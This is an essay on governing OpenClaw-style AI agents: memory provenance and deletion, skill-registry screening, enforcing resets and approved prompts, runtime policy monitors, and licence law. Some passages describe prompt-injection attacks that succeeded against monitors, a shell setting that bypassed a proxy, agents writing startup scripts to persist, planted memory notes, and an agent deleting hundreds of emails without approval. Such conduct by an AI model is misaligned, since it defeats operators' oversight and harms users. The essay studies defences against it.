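Other developers have built controls that do block actions. ClawHub's *Policy Engine* is an add-on that examines each tool call just before it runs and stops those that break the operator's rules. NVIDIA's NemoClaw puts OpenClaw in a sandbox with limits on files and network access. A programmer could write a similar add-on to check SOUL.md against an approved list. But the operator would have to install it and could remove it later.

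### How OpenClaw labels and forgets memories

A reset removes planted instructions along with everything else in memory. OpenClaw's maintainers have tried a more selective approach, which they explain in *Provenance*. The framework labels each indexed piece of memory by origin: owner, agent, untrusted or system. It stores the label outside the text, so a scam email can't be trusted just because it claims to come from the owner.

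Suppose an agent fetches a web page that contains a hidden instruction. OpenClaw marks everything the agent writes during the rest of that turn as untrusted. When the dreaming process later selects material to promote into MEMORY.md, it drops untrusted items before the model sees them. This closes one route into long-term memory, but an agent with file tools can still write to MEMORY.md directly. The developers don't claim that the labels stop every attempt to poison a memory, but if the labels work well, they weaken the case for wiping everything on a schedule.

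For memories that have already got in, OpenClaw has a command called `openclaw memory forget`. Suppose someone told their agent in March that they planned to leave their job, and dreaming saved this in MEMORY.md. In June they want it gone. OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion* sets out the procedure:

1. The user selects the March session by its ID. They could also select every session with a certain participant or from an outside source such as Gmail. They can't select a single fact.
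2. They run the command with `--dry-run` to preview what it would delete. Without that option, it deletes immediately and asks for no confirmation.
3. On the real run, OpenClaw first records the session as forgotten in the agent's database.
4. It then removes the memories it can trace to that session, along with their search entries and cached copies.
5. From then on, dreaming, imports of old conversations and search indexing all check the record and skip the session, even if the user rebuilds the index from scratch.

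The last step matters because the March transcript still exists. Without the record, OpenClaw could read the transcript again and relearn what the user had just deleted. The command misses other copies too:

| Where the information is | What the command does |
|---|---|
| A tracked entry in MEMORY.md | Removes the whole entry, even if other sessions contributed to it |
| An exact quotation in a memory file or dreaming's diary | Removes the whole line |
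| A direct edit by the agent or user | Usually leaves it, but may list the file for review |
| A paraphrase that OpenClaw did not track | Leaves it |
| The original transcript | Leaves it; a separate command deletes the session but ordinarily keeps an archive |
| Exports, outside backups and other add-ons' records | Leaves them |
| Another agent's memory | Leaves it until the user repeats the process for that agent |

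If the agent had written "avoid planning projects beyond the summer" in USER.md, that line would probably survive. The agent could also save the new job again if the user mentions it next week. The developers warn that an empty preview is "not a certificate that no related information remains".

These gaps exist even though the operator wants the deletion to succeed and the maintainers wrote all the code involved. An operator who wanted to keep the memory could exploit any of these gaps.

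### What a registry can refuse

The maintainers have more direct control over ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw add-ons known as skills. A skill combines a script with a file named SKILL.md, which tells the model in ordinary language how to use it. *VeriGrey* (2026), a study of agent security testing, reports that anyone with a GitHub account can upload a skill. The second most downloaded skill, "Find Skills", lets agents browse the registry and add more skills themselves.

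A registry that reviews skills also reviews prompts, because the model reads each skill's SKILL.md. For example, ClawHub could refuse a skill that restores an agent's memory after every reset.

ClawHub already screens skills for malware. It computes a hash of each skill, looks for it in the database of VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, and uploads the skill for analysis if there is no match (The Hacker News, 2026). ClawHub automatically approves skills that the scanner classifies as benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It repeats the scan daily in case a clean skill changes.

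TechInformed's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning for ClawHub skills* reports that the security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills and found critical flaws that exposed credentials in 283 of them, or about 7%. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, ClawHub has since removed the skills used in the early malicious campaigns or marked them as malicious.

OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills use external websites to hide in plain sight* found that skills deleted from the ClawHub registry remained in its public GitHub repository, which many people were copying for their own use. The maintainers could delete the skills from the repository too, but not from the copies people had already made.

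Screening for a reset rule would also be harder than screening for malware, because a script that backs up a folder, unlike one that steals passwords, has many innocent uses. SOUL.md, AGENTS.md and MEMORY.md don't come from the ClawHub registry, so ClawHub can't review them.

### Why a mandatory reset would be optional

Suppose the maintainers went further and released a version that deleted MEMORY.md every month, with no setting to turn this off. The change would affect only people who installed that version and left it unmodified. An operator who disliked it could keep the previous version, restore the file from a backup after each deletion, or remove the relevant lines from the source code, which OpenClaw's MIT licence permits. An operator who couldn't program could ask a coding agent to remove them.

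The maintainers might make the program contact their server each month and stop working if the memory reset hadn't happened. But the code for that check would also be public, so an operator could remove it along with the reset.

Once someone has made a version without the reset, others can download it. CoderClaw's documentation repeats much of OpenClaw's description of its system prompt under a different name, which suggests that CoderClaw is a fork of OpenClaw. A fork normally inherits the original's defaults, so a reset could also spread this way, but the fork's maintainers could remove it.

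Operators can also avoid a framework's restrictions by switching to a rival. Hermes Agent, for instance, reads the same kinds of text file, so an operator can reuse existing ones. A deployment tool listed on pkg.go.dev, a directory of software written in Go, supports OpenClaw, Hermes and five other frameworks. The operator picks one by changing a single line, although some add-ons and settings may not work after the switch.

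### How far would a new default spread?

Most operators have no strong views about memory and will never look for a fork. How widely a new default spreads among them depends on how soon they update and whether they then leave the setting alone. OpenClaw's *Automatic updates* says the automatic updater is off unless the operator enables it.

Scans for a serious security flaw give a rough idea of how fast OpenClaw users update, which nobody seems to have measured directly. The flaw let a malicious web page take control of an agent. According to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, version 2026.1.29 fixed it in late January, and researchers disclosed it on 3 February. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 9 February that the security company SecurityScorecard had found exposed OpenClaw control panels at 28,663 internet addresses, that it considered 63% of the deployments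 exploitable, and that many were running outdated versions.

If "exploitable" meant "missing the fix", about 37% had installed it within roughly eleven days. That doesn't quite fit with SecurityScorecard's count of 12,812 instances that an attacker could take over remotely, which is 45% of the addresses, or 32% of the 40,214 instances in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. On those figures, between 55% and 68% might have had the fix.

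Another scan suggests slower progress. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures*, by the security company Hunt.io, looked at the titles of 17,470 control panels:

| Title of the control panel | Share |
|---|---|
| Clawdbot Control | 68.9% |
| Moltbot Control | 22.3% |
| OpenClaw Control | 8.8% |

Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub* explains that these names, which Hunt.io took for competing versions of the software, belong to one project that changed from Clawdbot to Moltbot and then to OpenClaw within days. A panel's title is therefore probably a rough sign of its age, and fewer than one panel in ten showed the current name.

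These scans cover only agents visible from the internet, whose operators may be less careful than average. They also include new installations, which come with the latest fixes and make existing users look quicker to update than they are. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, cites late-March checks that found more than 500,000 exposed instances, of which over 15,000 were directly exploitable. That is only about 3%, but the checks used a different method from the earlier scans. The number of exploitable instances was no lower than in February, so the drop in their share may have come mostly from new users.

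A new default affects only installations that run the new version and keep the setting. If 37% have updated after eleven days and a generous 90% of those keep the setting, the default would reach a third of all installations. If the remaining operators kept updating at the same daily rate, the share running the new version would pass 50% after 17 days and reach 98% after three months. This projection is almost certainly too optimistic, because the keenest operators update first and some machines go years without an update.

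If *u* levels off at 80% and nine in ten operators keep a default, that default would reach 72% of installations. About 38,000 of the 135,000 running agents in The Next Web's April estimate would be unaffected.

*k* probably depends on how much the default bothers people. SecurityScorecard blamed many of the exposed control panels on unsafe defaults, which suggests that operators often leave a setting alone when nothing seems wrong. (OpenClaw's *Security* says that a regular installation now accepts only local connections, while container images still default to wider access.) A monthly reset that makes an agent forget its owner's preferences is much harder to ignore. If only three in ten operators kept it, it would reach 24% of installations.

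Security fixes give operators a strong reason to update. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counted 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April, or about six a day. The maintainers could bundle a reset with an important fix, and many people would install both. Others would delay the update to keep their agent's memory, leaving the agent open to attackers who could plant instructions in it.

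Defaults therefore suit restrictions that most operators would accept if they thought about them. The origin labels, for example, keep some untrusted text out of long-term memory without removing what the agent remembers about its owner. A monthly prompt to review old notes might also stay enabled, since an operator could deal with it in a minute. Deleting the notes outright would alienate the operators with the most memory to lose, who also have the most reason to learn how to turn the deletion off.

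## Can an organisation hold its own agents to resets and approved prompts?

Operators who would switch off a monthly reset at home may be unable to do so at work. An employer owns the computers and the network and pays for the model accounts, so it can set a rule, check that staff follow it and discipline those who don't. It can also give an agent a narrow job. An agent that handles refunds needs roughly the same instructions and the same few tools every day, so fixing them limits its usefulness much less than it would for a personal assistant.

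### A refund agent, step by step

Suppose a retailer wants an agent to answer refund requests. The agent reads the customer's ticket, looks up the order, and either pays the refund or passes the case to staff. Clawdapus, the deployment tool that supports OpenClaw, Hermes and five other frameworks, has most of the parts the retailer would need. Its documentation explains what these parts should do but gives no test results.

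The retailer starts by keeping the agent's instruction files in version control, where a change takes effect only after a second employee approves it. The deployment software mounts the approved files read-only, so the agent can't edit them. Clawdapus does this with AGENTS.md and keeps the original outside the agent's container (a sealed-off environment with its own files). Clawdapus's developers say that even an attacker with full control of the container could not rewrite the file. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) adds a hash check like the one in the clinic example, which a program called a policy engine runs at the start of every task.

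This step enforces the approved prompt set, but it doesn't cover text that arrives later. A customer can write an instruction into a ticket, and the model will read it along with the approved files.

Next, the retailer runs each ticket in its own container and destroys the container when the ticket closes. This deletes any transcripts, edited scripts and notes on the container's disk, including the kind of startup script that Bau Lab's agents wrote for themselves.

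A reset doesn't erase what the agent wrote in other systems. Suppose it adds a note to a ticket saying, "This customer is reliable, skip the receipt check." When the customer writes again three weeks later, a new instance finds the note in the ticket history. The ticket system now works as a memory, and the retailer can't wipe it because staff need the records. Code comments, calendar entries and emails can carry notes in the same way. The retailer could let the agent write only to fixed fields, such as an amount and a reason code, which leave little room for an instruction. That would work for refunds but not for an agent whose job is to write code or letters.

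The agent's credentials should expire with the container. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes a framework called AgentBound, in which the owner's long-term permission cannot be used to act directly. It only allows the system to issue a short-lived credential for each task. Before issuing one, the system fetches the latest version of the owner's signed rules, so a changed rule applies from the next task.

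Some memory is worth keeping, such as the fact that a courier's tracking page is often a day late. The retailer keeps it in a memory service on its own server and gives the agent nowhere else to save. Clawdapus can fetch relevant memories from such a service before each model call and send new material to it after each response. On the first of the month, the retailer can then delete everything in the service without relying on the agent or the staff who use it.

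Clawdapus also keeps a record of past sessions, and its `claw memory backfill` command replays that record into the memory service. An administrator who ran the command after a reset could restore much of the old memory. A reset would therefore have to cover the session record and the backups too.

The retailer also sends all model calls through one gateway. In Clawdapus, the gateway holds the real API keys and gives each agent a token that works only with that gateway. The retailer's firewall would block other routes to the model providers.

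A provider can't tell which part of a request is memory, but the retailer can check this at a gateway. It supplied both the instructions and the memories, so it can compare the request with its own copies and examine whatever is left over. Clawdapus doesn't do this yet. Its current gateway handles identity, routing, costs and budgets, and its developers plan a later version that checks prompts against the agent's instructions. Requests to an open-weight model on an employee's laptop or a chatbot on their phone wouldn't pass through any gateway.

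Finally, software checks each tool call before it runs. Clawdapus offers an agent no managed tools except those the operator has listed. The refund agent might get one tool to read and update tickets, one to look up orders, and one to pay refunds below a limit. This step supports the others, since an agent with no shell or email tool has fewer places to leave notes. OpenClaw's own policy plugin does not block calls, so the retailer would need something that does. Even then, the agent could misuse a tool it is supposed to have.

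### Rules about sequences of actions

Checking calls one at a time misses some of the worst outcomes. In an example from Kaptein and colleagues, an agent reads a confidential database and then emails someone outside the company. It may have permission to do both, but doing one after the other could leak the data. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the defences shipped with agents mostly apply fixed rules to individual calls or prompts.

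Kaptein and colleagues define a policy as a function

π(*A*, *P*, *a*, Σ) → [0, 1].

Here *A* is the agent's identity, *P* is the sequence of steps it has taken so far, *a* is its proposed next action, and Σ is a shared record of what the company's other agents have done. The result is the probability that the action would break the rule. Ordinary access control uses only *A* and the type of action. A system prompt is not a policy in this sense, because it can't stop an action.

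A policy of this kind could protect the refund agent's memory by returning 1 if the agent tried to save a memory after reading text from a customer, and 0 otherwise. This would keep planted instructions out of the memory store, but it would also stop the agent from learning anything from customers.

The engine combines all the policies into one score, 1 − ∏(1 − π<sub>*j*</sub>), which is the chance of breaking at least one rule if the risks are independent. Ten policies that each return 0.05 produce a score of 0.40, so a company could block a lot of ordinary work even when each policy's risk is low. Kaptein and colleagues recommend logging a new rule's results for a while before enforcing it. They present no experiments. Kyvvu, the company where Kaptein and Khan work, sells an engine based on similar ideas. Its scores indicate how serious a problem looks, and nobody has yet calibrated them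 against real violations.

Two systems from October 2026 show how a company might write such rules. In *Sapien* (2026), a policy describes the permitted sequences of tool calls, and a call runs only if the sequence so far could still become a permitted one. If the retailer's policy were "look up the order, check the receipt, pay", the system would block an agent that tried to pay first. *MENTOR* (2026) uses temporal logic, a formal language for describing order and time. When it blocks a call, it also tells the agent which call should come first or how to correct the arguments.

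*Sapien* uses a language model for rules written in ordinary language, and *MENTOR* uses one to label the task and some tool results. Those parts of the check can make the same kinds of mistake as any other classifier. *Formal Runtime Verification* tests its monitor offline on existing benchmarks, without a live agent. That makes the test easier to repeat, but it can't show what an agent would try next after being blocked.

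### What happened on a live OpenClaw agent

Sidik and Rokach (2026), in *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, tested a system called AgentWarden on a running copy of OpenClaw. AgentWarden predicts the type of task from the user's first message, writes an AGENTS.md for that session listing only the tools the task needs, and adds the other tools to OpenClaw's deny list. For summarizing a document, this reduced the number of tools from 15 to 4. There are only six task types, so a company that wanted approved prompts could review one template for each.

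A separate proxy inspects the tool calls in each model response before OpenClaw can run them. In a batch of 500 automated tasks, it intercepted 447 calls and blocked 117, including all 70 attempts to run shell commands. About 22 of the blocked calls were harmless file writes that a small language model, trained on only 273 examples, wrongly rejected. A hundred of the tasks were attacks. The agent's own model stopped more of them than the proxy did, refusing 54 while the proxy blocked 38, and the other eight produced no dangerous tool call.

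The results were much weaker on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 949 attack cases in which someone has hidden an instruction in text that a tool returns:

| | No defence | AgentWarden |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed | 90.7% | 89.7% |
| Tasks completed during an attack | 78.5% | 77.1% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 90.3% | 88.9% |

Sidik and Rokach explain that AgentWarden checks tool calls and not the text that tools return. But an attack on this benchmark normally succeeds only if the agent does something harmful, so the harmful calls must have passed the check. Presumably most of them used tools that the task also needed, as when an agent with permission to pay bills pays the attacker. A short tool list would therefore do little to stop someone from using a ticket to persuade the retailer's agent to issue an undeserved refund.

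AgentWarden was also supposed to learn which tools to offer for each task. In production tests, both trained versions offered only memory search for every task, so the system had to fall back on handwritten rules.

#### The assumption that nothing bypasses the check

All of these designs need every action to pass through the checking layer. Kaptein and colleagues call this "an architectural assumption, not a proven invariant", because an agent that can run code might write a script that contacts a service directly. Kaul and colleagues make the same assumption for AgentBound, exclude prompt injection from the attacks it defends against, and have yet to report empirical results.

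Sidik and Rokach found a bypass when they connected AgentWarden to another framework, DeepAgents. One DeepAgents setting ran shell commands directly on the host machine, and these returned real files without producing a tool call for the proxy to inspect. Turning that setting off and using a sandbox fixed the problem. A company would be safer enforcing its limits through the container and the firewall, which apply to scripts as well as tool calls, and adding the finer rules on top.

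The policy engine that checks agents' actions can also crash, and the company then has to choose between stopping every agent and letting them run unchecked. Kaptein and colleagues recommend stopping them wherever regulation requires guarantees, which means a crash can interrupt the business. Asking a person to approve each risky action can fail too, because a large number of agents can produce more requests than anyone can read properly.

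### Does a company's memory store really forget?

In *SuperLocalMemory 4.0*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) describe a memory store that a company can run on its own hardware, with access controls and a record of every deletion. They ran eleven component tests 200 times each, and the tested property held in all but one of the 2,200 runs. The median time to save a memory was between 10 and 17 milliseconds, so speed is not much of an objection. However, the full set of checks applies only to the main route for saving memories, and no test covered the whole path from agent to store.

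For anyone planning resets, the most useful finding from Bhardwaj and colleagues is that software can run without having any effect. One mechanism was meant to adjust the rate of forgetting for each memory according to its level of trust. The program called it for every fact, but it changed nothing because it looked for its data in the wrong table, and no error appeared. They found ten faults of this general kind in their own system.

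The retailer could test for such faults by saving a harmless marker sentence, running the reset, and searching later prompts at the gateway for the marker. This would catch a deletion that silently failed, although it could miss a paraphrase of the marker.

Controlling the memory store doesn't ensure that an agent reveals only what it should. *GateMem* (2026) tested agents that share one memory among several people. No method was consistently useful while also preventing unauthorised disclosure and the recovery of deleted information. Filtering memories by who was asking reduced leaks substantially, but often made the agent less helpful. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) introduces a harness that tests one shared memory store, MemClaw, on a live production service.

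### Agents that staff run without permission

None of this affects an agent that the company doesn't know about. An employee can install OpenClaw on a work laptop, or run it at home and connect it to their work email. Several employers banned the software in early 2026 because of this risk.

A Meta executive told their team to keep OpenClaw off their regular work laptops or risk losing their jobs, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*. Jason Grad, who heads the proxy company Massive, warned all 20 employees on 26 January, before any of them had installed it. A longer extract from the WIRED report on SoylentNews mentions a software company that allows only about 15 programs on its devices and expects its systems to block everything else. The South Korean technology companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun also banned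 OpenClaw, according to the OECD's *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident database.

In March, Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office computers. The Straits Times' *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* reports that some staff could not install it even on personal phones that used the company's network, while other notices only required prior approval. Several organisations had to report existing installations for security checks and possible removal. The details came from anonymous sources, and Reuters said it could not immediately verify them (Parashuraman, 2026). Some Chinese cities were meanwhile offering subsidies to companies that built on OpenClaw.

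Employers have banned commercial agents too. Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude Code in July after finding that Anthropic had used hidden code to track Chinese users, according to *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* (Shen, 2026).

These reports show that employers are willing to issue bans, but not how many employees obey them. Surveys suggest that many employers would not know whether their staff were complying. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) found that 21.1% of organisations could not account for unsanctioned agent activity. The share that could not tell whether staff were using unapproved AI tools of any kind rose from 6.3% in 2025 to 17.6% in 2026.

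Employees' own answers support this. IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026) reports that 49% of 2,000 workers surveyed in the UK and US said they used AI tools their employer had not approved. HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* reports a lower figure, up to a third, from 6,000 employees at large organisations. Both surveys cover AI tools in general, so someone who pastes an email into a chatbot counts the same as someone who runs an agent. Companies that sell security products, data management or computers paid for all three surveys, and the security and data management companies profit from worry about unapproved AI.

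An employer has more control over a work laptop than over a home computer. It can block unapproved programs on its own devices and look for unusual traffic on its network. It can also stop unapproved software from logging in to work email and calendars, which would remove most of a home agent's usefulness for work, but it can't stop an employee from copying a document by hand.

Massive later tested OpenClaw on isolated cloud machines, then released a product for OpenClaw agents. Offering staff an approved agent may do more than a ban to bring their use under the company's rules, if the agent is good enough that they prefer it.

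### What a reset costs

Frequent resets make an agent less useful. Staff have to explain their preferences again, and the agent repeats work it has already done. It may also lose instructions that kept it safe.

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to wait for approval before acting. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the real inbox was so large that OpenClaw had to compress the conversation and lost the instruction to wait. The agent deleted hundreds of emails before Yue could reach the computer and stop it.

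A memory reset could remove the same kind of instruction, although this incident did not involve one. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that the agent afterwards saved the rule in MEMORY.md, where it would survive compression. A monthly wipe of that file would delete the rule. A company that resets memory should therefore put every lasting safety rule in the approved prompt.

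*CoMemBench* (2026) roughly measures what agents lose when they can see less, by comparing groups of agents that shared their full context with groups that received only planned handovers. On coding tasks, full sharing raised the success rate from 0 to 16%, but a score for keeping information within its proper limits fell from 89.4 to 71.9. The test varied how much of each other's work the agents could see, not how long they remembered it, so it is only indirect evidence about resets.

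A hypothetical company shows how the costs grow. It has 200 agents, and after each reset an employee spends 20 minutes restoring what the agent needs to know. If someone plants an instruction at a random moment and nobody notices it, it remains for half the reset interval on average:

| Reset interval | Staff time per year | Average life of a planted instruction |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 800 hours | About 15 days |
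| One week | About 3,470 hours | 3.5 days |

Weekly resets would shorten the average exposure by about 12 days and take about 2,670 more hours a year. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the agent can do. An agent that pays refunds could lose a lot of money in 12 days, whereas one that drafts meeting notes probably could not. The benefit also disappears if the instruction is in an old email that the agent reads again soon after the reset.

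The company could avoid most of the drawbacks of resets by returning each agent to a reviewed state instead of an empty one. Before each reset, an employee would read what the agent had saved, move the useful facts into the version-controlled files, and discard the rest. For the refund agent, that might mean keeping the line about the slow courier and dropping the note about the reliable customer. The review also takes time, and a tired reviewer may approve a bad line, which would then come back after every reset with the company's approval.

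## Can a licence require resets or approved prompts?

An employer can tell its staff how to run an agent. The developers of a framework or a model have no such authority over strangers who download their work, but they can attach a licence, which gives people permission to use the work on certain terms. Suppose OpenClaw's foundation added this sentence to its licence:

> You may run this program only if you delete everything the agent has saved to memory at least once a month.

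If an operator downloads the new version and runs it for six months without deleting anything, the foundation's options depend on whether a court would treat the licence's deletion requirement as a condition or a covenant. The leading cases are American, and courts elsewhere may distinguish the two differently.

### Conditions and covenants

Copyright gives the owner of a program a few exclusive rights, mainly to copy, adapt and distribute it. A licence allows other people to do some of these things. When a term is a *condition*, the permission depends on it, so anyone who breaks the term and goes on copying infringes copyright. A *covenant* is a separate promise. Someone who breaks it keeps the permission, and the owner can sue only for breach of contract.

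A copyright claim is usually worth more than a contract claim. An owner who registered the program in time can ask for statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of loss. National Law Review's *New Code, Old Rules* (2026), an article on a dispute over AI-written code, gives the cap for ordinary infringement as $30,000 per work. For a breach of contract, a court normally awards the other side's loss, and the foundation loses no money when a user keeps an old MEMORY.md on a laptop.

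A US federal appeals court confirmed in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) that an open-source licence can contain conditions. Robert Jacobsen ran a project that made free software for model railways. Matthew Katzer's company copied some of its files into a commercial product and left out the authors' names and copyright notices. The licence allowed copying and modification "provided that" users met certain terms, such as marking their changes. The lower court had treated these terms as covenants, but the appeals court held that they were conditions, partly because "provided that" normally introduces a condition in California contract law.

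The words "only if" in the reset clause should have the same effect. But in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that a breach must also involve one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights to count as infringement. MDY sold Glider, a bot that played the online game World of Warcraft for its users. Blizzard, the game's maker, banned bots in its terms of use. The court held that players who used Glider broke their contract but did not infringe copyright, because using the bot did not involve any of Blizzard's exclusive rights.

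Blizzard argued that running the game copies it into the computer's working memory, so a player who used a bot was copying without permission. The court rejected this argument because it would let any software company turn conduct it disliked into copyright infringement by making a ban on that conduct a condition of running the program.

The reset clause has the same weakness as the bot ban. MEMORY.md contains the operator's own notes, and the foundation has no copyright in them. The foundation would do better to attach the reset to something copyright does cover:

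| Clause | Exclusive right involved | Likely result of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| You may run the program only if you delete the memory every month | None, apart from the copy a computer makes whenever it runs a program | Breach of contract |
| You may modify the program only if you leave the monthly reset in place | Adapting the program | Copyright infringement |
| You may distribute copies only if they include the monthly reset | Distributing the program | Copyright infringement |

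The last two clauses would give the foundation a claim against someone who publishes a fork without the reset. They wouldn't affect an operator who restores the memory from a backup after each reset, because that doesn't change the program.

A clause requiring approved prompts would fare about the same. The foundation may own the copyright in its template AGENTS.md and could forbid people to alter it. But an operator could write a new file from scratch, which the foundation's copyright would not cover.

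### Is there any copyright in model weights?

A model developer could put a reset clause in the licence for its weights. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that the developer may have nothing to license. Copyright protects human expression but doesn't cover procedures or purely functional things. A developer's staff choose the data and design the training process, but software then sets the parameters automatically. Henderson and Lemley think a court could well regard the resulting weights as functional. The developer would then have no exclusive right to enforce through the reset clause, and the licence would be at most a contract.

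Contracts bind only the people who agreed to them. If someone accepts the developer's terms and then posts the weights on another site, the next person to download them has not agreed to those terms. US copyright law can also override state contract law, a rule called pre-emption. Henderson and Lemley explain that some courts will not enforce a contract that forbids copying something that copyright law allows people to copy.

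One reply is that copyright already protects numbers that no person wrote directly, such as the machine code a compiler produces from a programmer's source code. Developers also make creative decisions about which training data to include, and copyright can protect a creative selection. But a compiler translates a text that someone wrote, while any particular decision by the developer would be hard to find in the finished weights. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) consider the law on distributing models with applications fairly settled, because models work like other software components and courts have enforced open-source conditions. At least one of those cases, *Jacobsen*, concerned files that people had written, so it doesn't answer Henderson and Lemley's argument.

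The better reply relies on contract. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), another federal appeals court enforced the licence on a CD-ROM of telephone listings even though it assumed the listings had no copyright. Pre-emption mainly threatens terms that restrict copying. A reset clause restricts what operators keep in their own files, so a court would have less reason to strike it down. Because the clause has so little to do with copying, it makes a poor copyright condition but might hold up quite well as a contract term. A developer could probably bind a person who clicked "I agree" on the download page, but not the people who got the weights from that person.

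Copyright protects framework code more clearly, but perhaps not all of it. Programmers now have coding agents write much of their software, and Henderson and Lemley argue that pure model output has no copyright either. A foundation that sued over a fork might have to show which parts a person wrote.

At least one legislature has relied on licence terms anyway. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers to embed hidden labels in the content their systems generate. A developer that licenses such a system must require the licensee to preserve the labelling, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled the labelling. A legislature could require a reset clause in the same way. The developer would still have to find out about the breach, and revoking the licence may not achieve much if the system isn't protected by copyright. Henderson and Lemley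 would prefer statutes that prohibit harmful uses directly.

### Terms of service as contracts

A provider doesn't need copyright in its model's weights, because it never hands them over. Customers accept its terms when they open an account, so it can easily prove there is a contract. It could add a reset clause at the next update. Business customers would probably have to accept the clause or leave. Consumers in the EU and Britain could ask a court to strike it out as unfair, and that challenge might succeed against a rule that makes people delete their own notes.

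Suing over a breach would hardly be worthwhile, since the provider would have trouble proving any loss. The provider could set fixed damages in its terms, but courts generally refuse to enforce a sum that works as a penalty. Closing the account is cheaper and faster, as Anthropic's handling of third-party tools illustrates. When Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2024, developers had enforced their terms only by suspending accounts, and the two knew of no developer that had sued for damages or an injunction.

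A recent case suggests that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, may not help a provider enforce its terms. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI assistant used customers' Amazon accounts at their request, allegedly without identifying itself as an AI agent and against Amazon's terms of service. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that a district court ordered a preliminary injunction in March. The Ninth Circuit vacated it on 4 August and returned the case to the lower court, in a decision that depended on what counts as "access" to a computer. Skipping a reset has even less to do with access, because the operator has permission to call the API and the undeleted memory is on the operator's own machine.

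### Why the clause would not be open source

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, maintains the Open Source Definition, a list of ten criteria for open-source licences. One criterion is that a licence must allow people to modify the program and distribute the result. A clause that forbids removing the reset code violates this criterion. Another criterion is that a licence may not exclude any field of use. The monthly deletion rule would prevent researchers from using OpenClaw to study how an agent changes over a year.

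The foundation would lose the label and probably some corporate users too. Companies like standard licences because their lawyers already know them. The Open Source Initiative's *User beware* warns that anyone using software under a modified licence needs professional advice about which rights they have. Some companies would probably switch to another framework rather than pay for that advice.

The clause also would not cover existing copies. The foundation could publish OpenClaw's next version on stricter terms, but people with an earlier version would keep their rights under the MIT licence. Developers could use any existing fork to continue the project without the clause. Something similar happened after HashiCorp put Terraform, a popular tool for managing servers, under a more restrictive licence in August 2023. Within weeks, other developers had used the last open version to start a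 rival project, now called OpenTofu.

### The AGPL and the right to remove a restriction

The foundation might look for a licence that applies to every fork. Copyleft licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to use the same licence. The GNU Affero General Public License, version 3 (AGPL), also requires people who run a modified version as a network service to offer its source code to the users, as IE-Forum (2026) explains in a legal opinion. So the foundation could release OpenClaw under the AGPL and add the reset clause at the end of the licence.

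Section 7 of the AGPL lets copyright holders add six kinds of term, covering matters such as warranties, author credits, trademarks and indemnities. A clause requiring operators to delete memory doesn't fit any of them. Under the licence, every other added term that limits users' rights is a "further restriction", and a recipient who finds one "may remove that term". An operator could apparently remove the memory clause and continue under the plain AGPL.

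Software Freedom Conservancy's *AGPLv3§7¶4 Empowers Users to Thwart Badgeware* (2026) describes the problem that led to this rule. Under an older version of the licence, a company could include the full licence text and then prohibit commercial use in a separate file. People who recognised the licence's name might build a business on the software before they noticed the prohibition.

#### Neo4j v. PureThink

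A US court has nevertheless refused to let a recipient remove an added licence term. Neo4j, a database company, released a version of its Enterprise Edition under the AGPL plus the Commons Clause, which restricts selling the software. John Mark Suhy, whose company PureThink was a Neo4j partner until 2017, helped found a group that published a fork called ONgDB. In *Neo4j, Inc. v. PureThink, LLC* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023), Neo4j alleged that Suhy had removed or altered its licence and ownership information in at least 28 source files. Suhy had replaced Neo4j's version of the licence with the plain AGPL.

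In May 2021, Judge Edward Davila held that Suhy had no right to remove the Commons Clause. The AGPL addresses the licensee as "you", and the judge concluded that its ban on further restrictions applies to people who receive the software and pass it on. As the owner, Neo4j could license its work on any terms.

The Ninth Circuit upheld a preliminary injunction in 2022 and read section 7 in the same way. Mitchell (2022) points out that the appeals court marked its decision as unpublished and non-precedential, and that neither court mentioned the Open Source Initiative. Some people nevertheless took the decision as a ruling on what "open source" means, including the Open Source Initiative, which welcomed it in *Court affirms it’s false advertising to claim software is Open Source*.

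In October 2023, Davila also ruled for Neo4j under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which in certain circumstances prohibits removing copyright information from a work. In July 2024, the court ordered $597,000 in damages.

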